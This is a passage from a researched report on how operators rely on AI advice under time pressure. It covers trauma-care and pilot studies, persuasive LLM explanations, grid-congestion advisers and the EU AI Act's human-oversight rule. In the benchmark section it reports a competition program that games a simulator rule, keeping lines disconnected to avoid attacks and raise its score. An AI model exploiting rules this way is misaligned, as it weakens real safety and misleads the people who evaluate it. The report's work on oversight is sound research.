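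Participants were right in 36 of 71 decisions (51%) when the recommendation was wrong and in 132 of 203 (65%) when it was right. Mastrianni and colleagues gave wrong recommendations only for borderline cases, which were harder, so this gap does not measure the harm done by wrong advice. Across all the cases with recommendations, they found no significant effect of whether the recommendation was correct.

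Comparing first and final answers is more revealing.

| | Wrong first answer, right advice | Right first answer, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions** | 66 | 31 |
| **Ended with the right answer** | 15 switched | 29 kept their answer |
| **Rate** | 23% | 94% |

The doctors almost always resisted wrong advice, but they also usually ignored advice that would have corrected them. They may therefore have resisted wrong advice largely because they were reluctant to change any answer. By comparison, the typical participant in Johnson's bone-disease experiment gave up a correct answer more than half the time after wrong advice. The difference may be due to the doctors' expertise or to how little time they had to reconsider.

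It is also unclear how much of the overall gain came from the recommendations. The two AI displays were identical until the spoken report ended, but final answers that participants chose before then were right 64% of the time with the display that would later give a recommendation and 55% of the time with the one that would not.

Part of this gap exists because anyone who corrected an answer after seeing the recommendation no longer counted in the earlier group. But putting those 16 wrong answers back would lower the 64% only to about 61%. Differences between the cases, or chance, may explain the rest.

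In 134 of 408 decisions, the recommendation appeared only after participants had answered and moved to the next case. Earlier recommendations would have reached more participants but would have used less information about the patient. Some participants worried that ignoring a recommendation could damage their team's trust or have legal consequences, which might make real doctors less willing to reject one.

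### Advice before or after a first judgement

In the trauma cases, most people made up their minds before they saw the recommendation. Other experiments have varied how much time people had. Mastrianni and colleagues describe one by Rastogi's group in which people saw an AI prediction at the start of a task. With more time, they were more likely to adjust their answers far enough away from wrong predictions. In an experiment by Cao's group, people answered first and then saw a recommendation, which they were more likely to accept when they had more time.

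In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to the first answer they had, whether it was the AI's or their own, so the results are less contradictory than they look. Haste may therefore lead people to accept more wrong advice when the advice comes before their own answer, and to reject more good advice when it comes after. Cao's result supports only part of this, because it concerns acceptance in general and does not separate right advice from wrong.

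In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure answered significantly faster when they received advice before making their own judgement than when they received it afterwards, and were about as accurate. This favours giving advice first in an emergency, although Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening results favour letting people look first.

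Groups with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. People who see its advice first accept 76 of the 80 right recommendations and reject 4 of the 20 wrong ones. People who answer before seeing the advice accept 68 and reject 12. Both groups make 80 correct decisions, but the second catches three times as many of the adviser's errors. Answering first would be better if following wrong advice did more harm than ignoring right advice, provided that people still had time to act.

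Rastogi, Cao and Swaroop all tested people who were not experts in the tasks, which included predicting students' performance, estimating quantities and choosing medication.

### Forcing people to think first

Some designers deliberately slow people down before they can accept a system's advice, a technique that Zana Buçinca and other researchers call cognitive forcing. The system might delay its recommendation or show it only after the person gives a provisional answer.

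Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that have improved people's ability to rely on AI appropriately. But Mastrianni and colleagues report that cognitive forcing, such as delaying the advice or requiring an answer before showing it, can make people accept fewer recommendations, whether right or wrong. Users also found such systems less useful.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose forcing people to answer first cuts acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by 5 points. If the adviser is wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, people accept 20 fewer wrong recommendations but reject 45 more right ones. Forcing them to answer first then reduces total harm only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. With the same changes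 in acceptance, it increases the number of correct decisions if the adviser is wrong more than 20% of the time.

An extra step is hardest to justify when damage grows by the second, but it may add little delay if the adviser needs time to collect data anyway. The trauma participants usually formed a view while listening to the report, so the later recommendation made some of them reconsider without slowing them overall. Grid operators might similarly record a first choice while an adviser waits for another measurement.

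### Explanations written to persuade

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these arguments improve decisions. Its 320 online participants judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income.

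All participants saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the instructions the model received. A quarter saw only the predictions. The others also read explanations that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only a prediction. Reliance tapered off with the explanations meant to be most persuasive, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance.

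The explanations seemed to increase acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This comparison was exploratory, so another experiment needs to confirm it. If the result holds, the explanations made people more compliant without making them better at spotting errors.

More compliance could still raise accuracy slightly. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people accept an extra 5% of its predictions, regardless of whether they are right. Over 100 decisions, people would gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 1.5, which raises accuracy by two percentage points. An experiment could easily fail to detect a gain this small.

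The most persuasive explanations also made people slower to answer. Each explanation appeared word by word, and the researchers started timing only after all of it had appeared, so their figures leave out much of the reading time that an operator in an emergency would also need.

GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect the newer models to change the results substantially, but they did not repeat the experiment with people.

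Whatever the model's age, if it both makes the prediction and writes the explanation, a wrong prediction comes with an argument in its favour. The argument helps only if the operator can check it. An operator can check "The Alder sensor reads 431 kV" against a particular instrument, while "regional conditions strongly indicate a dangerous overvoltage" sounds more authoritative but is harder to test.

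A general warning about an adviser may not help with individual cases either. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed 48 non-experts charts of an AI's supposed ethnic bias while they made simulated parole decisions. Participants treated groups more equally than they did without the AI, but their overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

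### Choosing a format

Evidence that confidence figures help is mixed, although they seem especially useful because the override rule depends on the probability that the automation is wrong. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which uncertainty information improved decisions, but Raees and Papangelis list the display of an AI's uncertainty as having no effect. Some doctors interviewed by Mastrianni's team found risk levels hard to interpret without a clear recommendation. An adviser may also report high confidence in a wrong answer if it does not account for a possible sensor fault, as in the Alder alarm.

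An operator who has been told what an action should do can find an error afterward by comparing the result with the prediction. If the operator connects the reactor and Alder's reading keeps rising while Birch's voltage falls, Alder's sensor is probably faulty. This check is most useful when the action is easy to reverse. Layton's flight-planning experiment cannot show how much such predictions help, because pilots in all the groups could see the fuel use and arrival time for each route.

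The Alder alarm would probably work best with a short recommendation beside the readings from both substations. An operator with only seconds could act on the recommendation, and one with a little longer could notice the disagreement. The closest tested example is the trauma display that combined information with recommendations, but its results do not show that the combination was better than information alone.

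| Format | Time cost | Error it can expose | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Command** | Probably the lowest, since the operator need not choose an action | None, unless the operator checks elsewhere | Moderate evidence of greater harm when wrong, from one experiment with 27 pilots |
| **Status** | Time to interpret the readings and choose an action | A reading that conflicts with others | Moderate evidence that it is safer than a command when wrong; no significant gain in the trauma experiment |
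| **Confidence** | Little, if the operator understands the figure | Doubt that the adviser has calculated, but not a fault it has missed | Weak and mixed |
| **Reasons** | Reading time, plus slower answers after very persuasive text | Dependence on one sensor or a doubtful assumption | Fairly good evidence of no large gain in accuracy among novices; weaker evidence on accepting wrong advice |
| **Predicted consequence** | Time to compare outcomes | Side effects, or a faulty model if the result differs from the prediction | Weak, with no direct comparison |
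| **Commit-first** | An extra step, unless the operator would decide before the advice is ready anyway | A conflict between the operator's judgement and the advice | Moderate evidence that it is slower under time pressure; mixed evidence on whether it preserves good advice |

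## AI advisers for grid operators and the EU rule on human oversight

Several European grid companies and research groups are developing AI advisers that recommend how to relieve an overloaded power line. Operators in a control room already use one of them, the Dutch GridOptions tool, to plan for the next day. Advisers meant for an emergency in progress have only been tested in simulators. From December 2027, EU law will require that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can understand it, disregard its output and stop it. Operators could do all of this in a 30-minute emergency, but very little of it in a 30-second one.

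### From an overloaded line to a recommendation

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how much power different generators produce, but this is expensive. It is cheaper to reroute the power by switching connections at substations, where lines meet and connect to thick conductors called busbars. An operator can open the link between two busbars and divide the lines between them, which shifts power onto less heavily loaded lines without changing any generator's output.

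Choosing switching actions is difficult because there are so many options. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) counts 405 possible switching actions on a test grid with only 14 substations, which allows more than 66 million sequences of three actions.

*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) presents an adviser that searches these sequences much as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches for chess moves. When the grid enters an unsafe state, a neural network picks out promising actions and the adviser simulates their effects. The operator receives a ranked list, uses a load-flow simulation to calculate how much power each line would carry under each option, and chooses one. A later version, described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*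 (2023), also takes into account whether the grid could survive another failure after the change.

Some programs first screen candidates with a quick approximation. If an operator opens line *e*, the flow on another line *l* becomes roughly

new *f*<sub>l</sub> = *f*<sub>l</sub> + *L* × *f*<sub>e</sub>

where *f*<sub>l</sub> and *f*<sub>e</sub> are the flows before switching and *L* is the share of line *e*'s flow that moves to line *l*. A negative *L* means that opening line *e* relieves line *l*.

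In an invented example, line A carries 520 MW and its limit is 500. Opening line B, which carries 100 MW, would reduce the flow on A to 480 MW, because *L* is −0.4 for A. But *L* is 0.5 for line C, so the flow on C would rise from 260 MW to 310, above its limit of 300. The adviser discards this option. It then simulates splitting a substation, which would leave A carrying 470 MW and C 285, and ranks that option first.

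*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes an operator who monitors the grid at five-minute intervals and receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and the adviser's confidence. The operator can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for another action. In the example, a careful operator would run the load-flow calculation, check that the grid could withstand the loss of another line, and order the switching. The next measurements should show line A near 470 MW.

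However, the load-flow check won't catch a mistake caused by a faulty sensor if the load-flow program uses the same reading as the adviser. The Patriot crew that checked for a reply from the Tornado had the same problem. To catch such an error, the operator needs a measurement that the adviser did not use.

### What grid companies use and what they are still testing

Tjhay's work is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's three ways of sharing control. The AI can advise while people carry out every action, people and AI can both decide and act, or the AI can run the process alone and return control to people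 when something fails.

GridOptions only advises operators at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. They use it in the evening to plan for the next day, so they can wait about an hour for an answer. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report in *GridOptions Tool* that the first version covered nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid where many new solar parks wanted connections. The program calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations, discards arrangements that would overload a line, and searches for plans that balance low line loading against little switching. It narrows these to about 20 to 30 plans for a day. Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

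The first deployed version used a fixed shortlist of plans, because a new set every day would have taken too long to compute and been hard for operators to absorb. The designers expected to revise the shortlist about once a month after going through new plans with the operators, so operators could study each plan before they needed it.

This version of GridOptions relied on search and optimisation, not machine learning, although researchers often describe the tool as one of the first AI-based advisers in a transmission control room. Operators' response to it may therefore be weak evidence of how they would treat a neural network whose reasoning they could not follow.

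Switzerland's national grid company, Swissgrid, has automated a different task. Its Optimizer selects balancing energy, the reserve power that corrects a mismatch between supply and demand. According to Swissgrid (2026), operators hardly used the advisory version, partly because it took too much time, and the company brought in interns to help raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, it turned the adviser into an autopilot that activates the energy itself. Operators regularly check the results, but Swissgrid does not explain how they would stop the autopilot. The company removed the approval step because it was a burden in routine work, not because an emergency left no time for it.

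AI4REALNET's own adviser for real-time use is an open-source package called AINETUS. Bessa (2026) planned to combine its components on a computer system at RTE, the French grid operator, in April 2026. LF Energy, which hosts the package, lists it at the "Sandbox" stage and says in *AINETUS* that developers train and validate its agents in a simulator called Grid2Op.

| Use | Example | Time for a person to decide | Status in late 2026 |
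|---|---|---|---|
| **Day-ahead planning** | GridOptions | Hours | Deployed at TenneT |
| **Real-time advice on overloads** | AINETUS | Minutes | In development, with tests in simulation |
| **Autonomous balancing** | Swissgrid's Optimizer | None before each action | Deployed since 2025 |
| **Autonomous relief of overloads** | Programs in grid-control competitions | None | Simulated only |

An AI adviser that works in a simulator must still be shown to work on a live grid. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026) proposes doing this in three stages: written requirements, offline development and supervised online operation, with criteria for moving from one to the next.

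In the United States, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science and energy, is also funding such tools. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that they include AI for managing grid operations, speeding up studies of new grid connections and supporting operators in real time. NERC's rule that a separate monitor must watch alarm software would also suit AI advisers, because an adviser that froze without warning could mislead operators as FirstEnergy's silent alarms did.

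### What the benchmarks measure

In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (November 2026), Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues reported results from an AI4REALNET competition. Their program had to run a simulated grid with 186 lines for a week at a time, through changing weather, planned maintenance and sudden line failures. It completed the week in 189 of 208 test scenarios, or 91%. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds.

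In this simulation, a line trips after being overloaded for more than three five-minute steps in a row, or immediately if it reaches twice its limit. If a program decides in under a second, an operator would therefore have about 15 minutes to check its choice after a moderate overload. But the program carried out its own decisions, so the benchmark does not show whether an operator could have understood them in that time.

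Part of the result also depended on a competition rule. The simulated attacker that caused the sudden failures could not strike a region where one of its target lines was already out of service, so the program kept one such line disconnected in each of three regions. It completed 706 of 764 practice scenarios with this tactic and 679 when the researchers stopped it from opening those lines, which raised the number of attacks from 62 to 2,378. Taking no action completed only 152 scenarios, so the tactic was not the main reason for the program's success.

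Disconnecting a line does not stop a real storm from hitting the region, and it leaves the grid with less spare capacity when the storm arrives. An operator who refused a recommendation to disconnect the line would usually be right, but would lower the program's score.

The program chose its actions by optimisation and simulation; its designers also tried learned components but found no clear benefit. Learning worked better for Zetto and colleagues, whose best agent kept the 14-substation grid running for 98.43% of the available time on average, compared with 10.5% when nobody intervened. The 98.43% is not comparable with the 91%, because the grid was much smaller and agents earned partial credit for scenarios they failed to finish. It is also an average of the best performance from each of four training runs.

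Zetto's agents learned fastest when given only how heavily loaded each line was. Adding voltages and other data did not improve their best results. This makes sense for a task limited to preventing overloads, but an adviser given only line loads would have missed the rising voltage that caused the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Voltage control is still a planned use of AINETUS, and GridOptions' designers named voltage as a possible addition to later versions.

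### Tests with false data but no operators

Tjhay and colleagues designed tests that feed an adviser false measurements while the simulated grid itself stays unchanged. One program imitates sensor faults by deleting or distorting readings at random, for 30 minutes on average. Two others imitate attackers and can change readings by up to 10%, an amount that earlier research found the grid's usual data checks could miss. One alters the readings at every step, and the other learns when an attack would do the most harm. The researchers then measure how often the adviser's choice changes, how long the grid survives and how well the adviser recovers.

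These tests address the danger in the invented Alder alarm, where one bad sensor led to a harmful recommendation, but they don't measure how operators react. Suppose two advisers each give wrong advice in 5% of cases. Operators accept one in ten of the first adviser's errors, which are absurd, and nine in ten of the second's, which are plausible. The second adviser causes nine times as many wrong actions, although the two change their advice equally often. One of the measures gives an agent a higher stability score when its corrupted choice resembles the original, and that resemblance could make the error harder to spot.

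TenneT has tested GridOptions with operators. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who used it. All of them completed the set tasks, some with help, and the average scores were 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. The researchers note that the test included no poor suggestions and that a more stressful situation might have produced different results. The three operators who rated their workload put it at the bottom of the scale, so the test did not resemble an emergency.

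AI4REALNET has also prepared tests with people. It has defined 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, with procedures for assessing workload and trust, according to the project's official report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The report gives no results from operators.

No published trial appears to have tested how grid operators respond to wrong AI advice under a time limit. The closest evidence comes from pilots, doctors and students, who do not share grid operators' training or tools.

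### What Article 14 requires and when it applies

The EU's AI Act lets companies use AI in critical infrastructure but sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider of such a system (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) to design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can do so.

Those people should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to interpret its output correctly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that these duties come on top of others, including risk management, accuracy and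 robustness.

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers grid AI only if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. A program that prevents overloads is more likely to qualify than one that only picks the cheapest balancing energy, but the status of tools that do some of both is debatable. Tjhay and colleagues treat the relief of overloaded lines as a high-risk task. Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Act would not normally cover Swissgrid's use of its autopilot.

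The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). For high-risk AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*). Article 14 therefore does not bind grid companies until December 2027.

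### Thirty minutes and thirty seconds

Suppose an overloaded line will trip in 30 minutes. New measurements arrive within five minutes, and the adviser responds in seconds. The operator takes three minutes to compare the options, four to run a load-flow check and five to arrange the switching. The total is about 17 minutes, which leaves about 13 to get a second opinion or correct a mistake.

The collapse in Spain and Portugal took 27 seconds once power plants began to trip. An adviser that receives data every five minutes has only a one in ten chance of receiving any during a 30-second event, with or without human oversight. Only a controller with much faster measurements could respond at all, and it could not wait for human approval.

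| Duty under Article 14 | Overload lasting 30 minutes | Voltage collapse lasting 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand the system's limits** | The operator can check whether the situation is one the adviser can handle | Useful only if engineers have already turned those limits into settings |
| **Stay aware of automation bias** | A reminder may prompt a check against independent readings | No time for the check |
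| **Interpret the output** | The operator can compare plans and ask for reasons | At most a glance at a status light |
| **Disregard or reverse the output** | The operator can choose another plan or undo the switching | The action has probably taken effect, and its result may be irreversible |
| **Stop the system** | The operator can return to manual control | Stopping may disable the only equipment that is fast enough |

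Knowing about automation bias gives operators little protection, even when they have half an hour. In Skitka's experiments, training did not help students notice events that the aid had missed.

The duty to provide a stop button is also hard to meet because a power grid cannot simply be halted like a machine tool. If an operator switched off the competition program described above, the lines it had deliberately disconnected would stay disconnected, so a safe stop would need a plan for reconnecting them. A temporary intervention of the kind Herrmann describes would often be safer. For example, an operator could block switching at one substation with a doubtful sensor while the program continued to manage the rest of the grid. Herrmann also cites EU guidelines acknowledging that intervening in every decision may be neither possible nor desirable.

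In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person whose approval the system needs from a person who can only correct it, and add that people can also exercise control beforehand by setting limits. Control of this last kind is possible even when an action is too fast for a person to intervene. Nobody can correct a self-driving car during emergency braking, for example, but someone can adjust in advance how readily it brakes. On a grid, engineers could do the same through the settings of automatic shunt reactors, and operators could review each event and change the settings for the next one.

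### Real control or someone to blame

Supporters of Article 14 can point out that it makes oversight a design requirement. A provider could not sell a high-risk adviser whose limits are hidden from operators or whose advice they cannot refuse. The rule that people must understand what a system can and cannot do is aimed at problems such as Boeing's failure to tell pilots about MCAS. Baum and Laux also read the Act as requiring that overseers be prepared and able to intervene, not merely that someone be in a position to do so. On that reading, a veto would not count as oversight if it expired before operators could use it.

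The opposing argument is that Article 14 lists overseers' powers without setting a minimum time to use them. A company could install a stop button, warn its staff about automation bias and still leave them only ten seconds to act. After a blackout, its records would show that a trained person had been watching and had not pressed the button. This problem could arise under the approach in Bessa's presentation, which calls for AI because grids need faster decisions, while humans "remain accountable". One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

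Article 14's requirements apply to the design of the system, so they do not place blame on individual operators. But an employer or investigator could still blame an operator for failing to press an available stop button. That might be fair if the event lasted 30 minutes and the operator had good information and had practised, but it would rarely be fair if the event lasted 30 seconds.

Regulators could prevent much of this by requiring providers to show that operators have enough time to intervene, much as nuclear safety standards require. A grid regulator could ask for simulator trials, including some with wrong advice, that measure how long trained operators take to notice an error and stop or reverse the action. If they need four minutes and the grid will collapse in 30 seconds, the provider should not be allowed to list the operator as a safeguard for that event. The provider would have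 to show that the automatic limits are safe without operator intervention.
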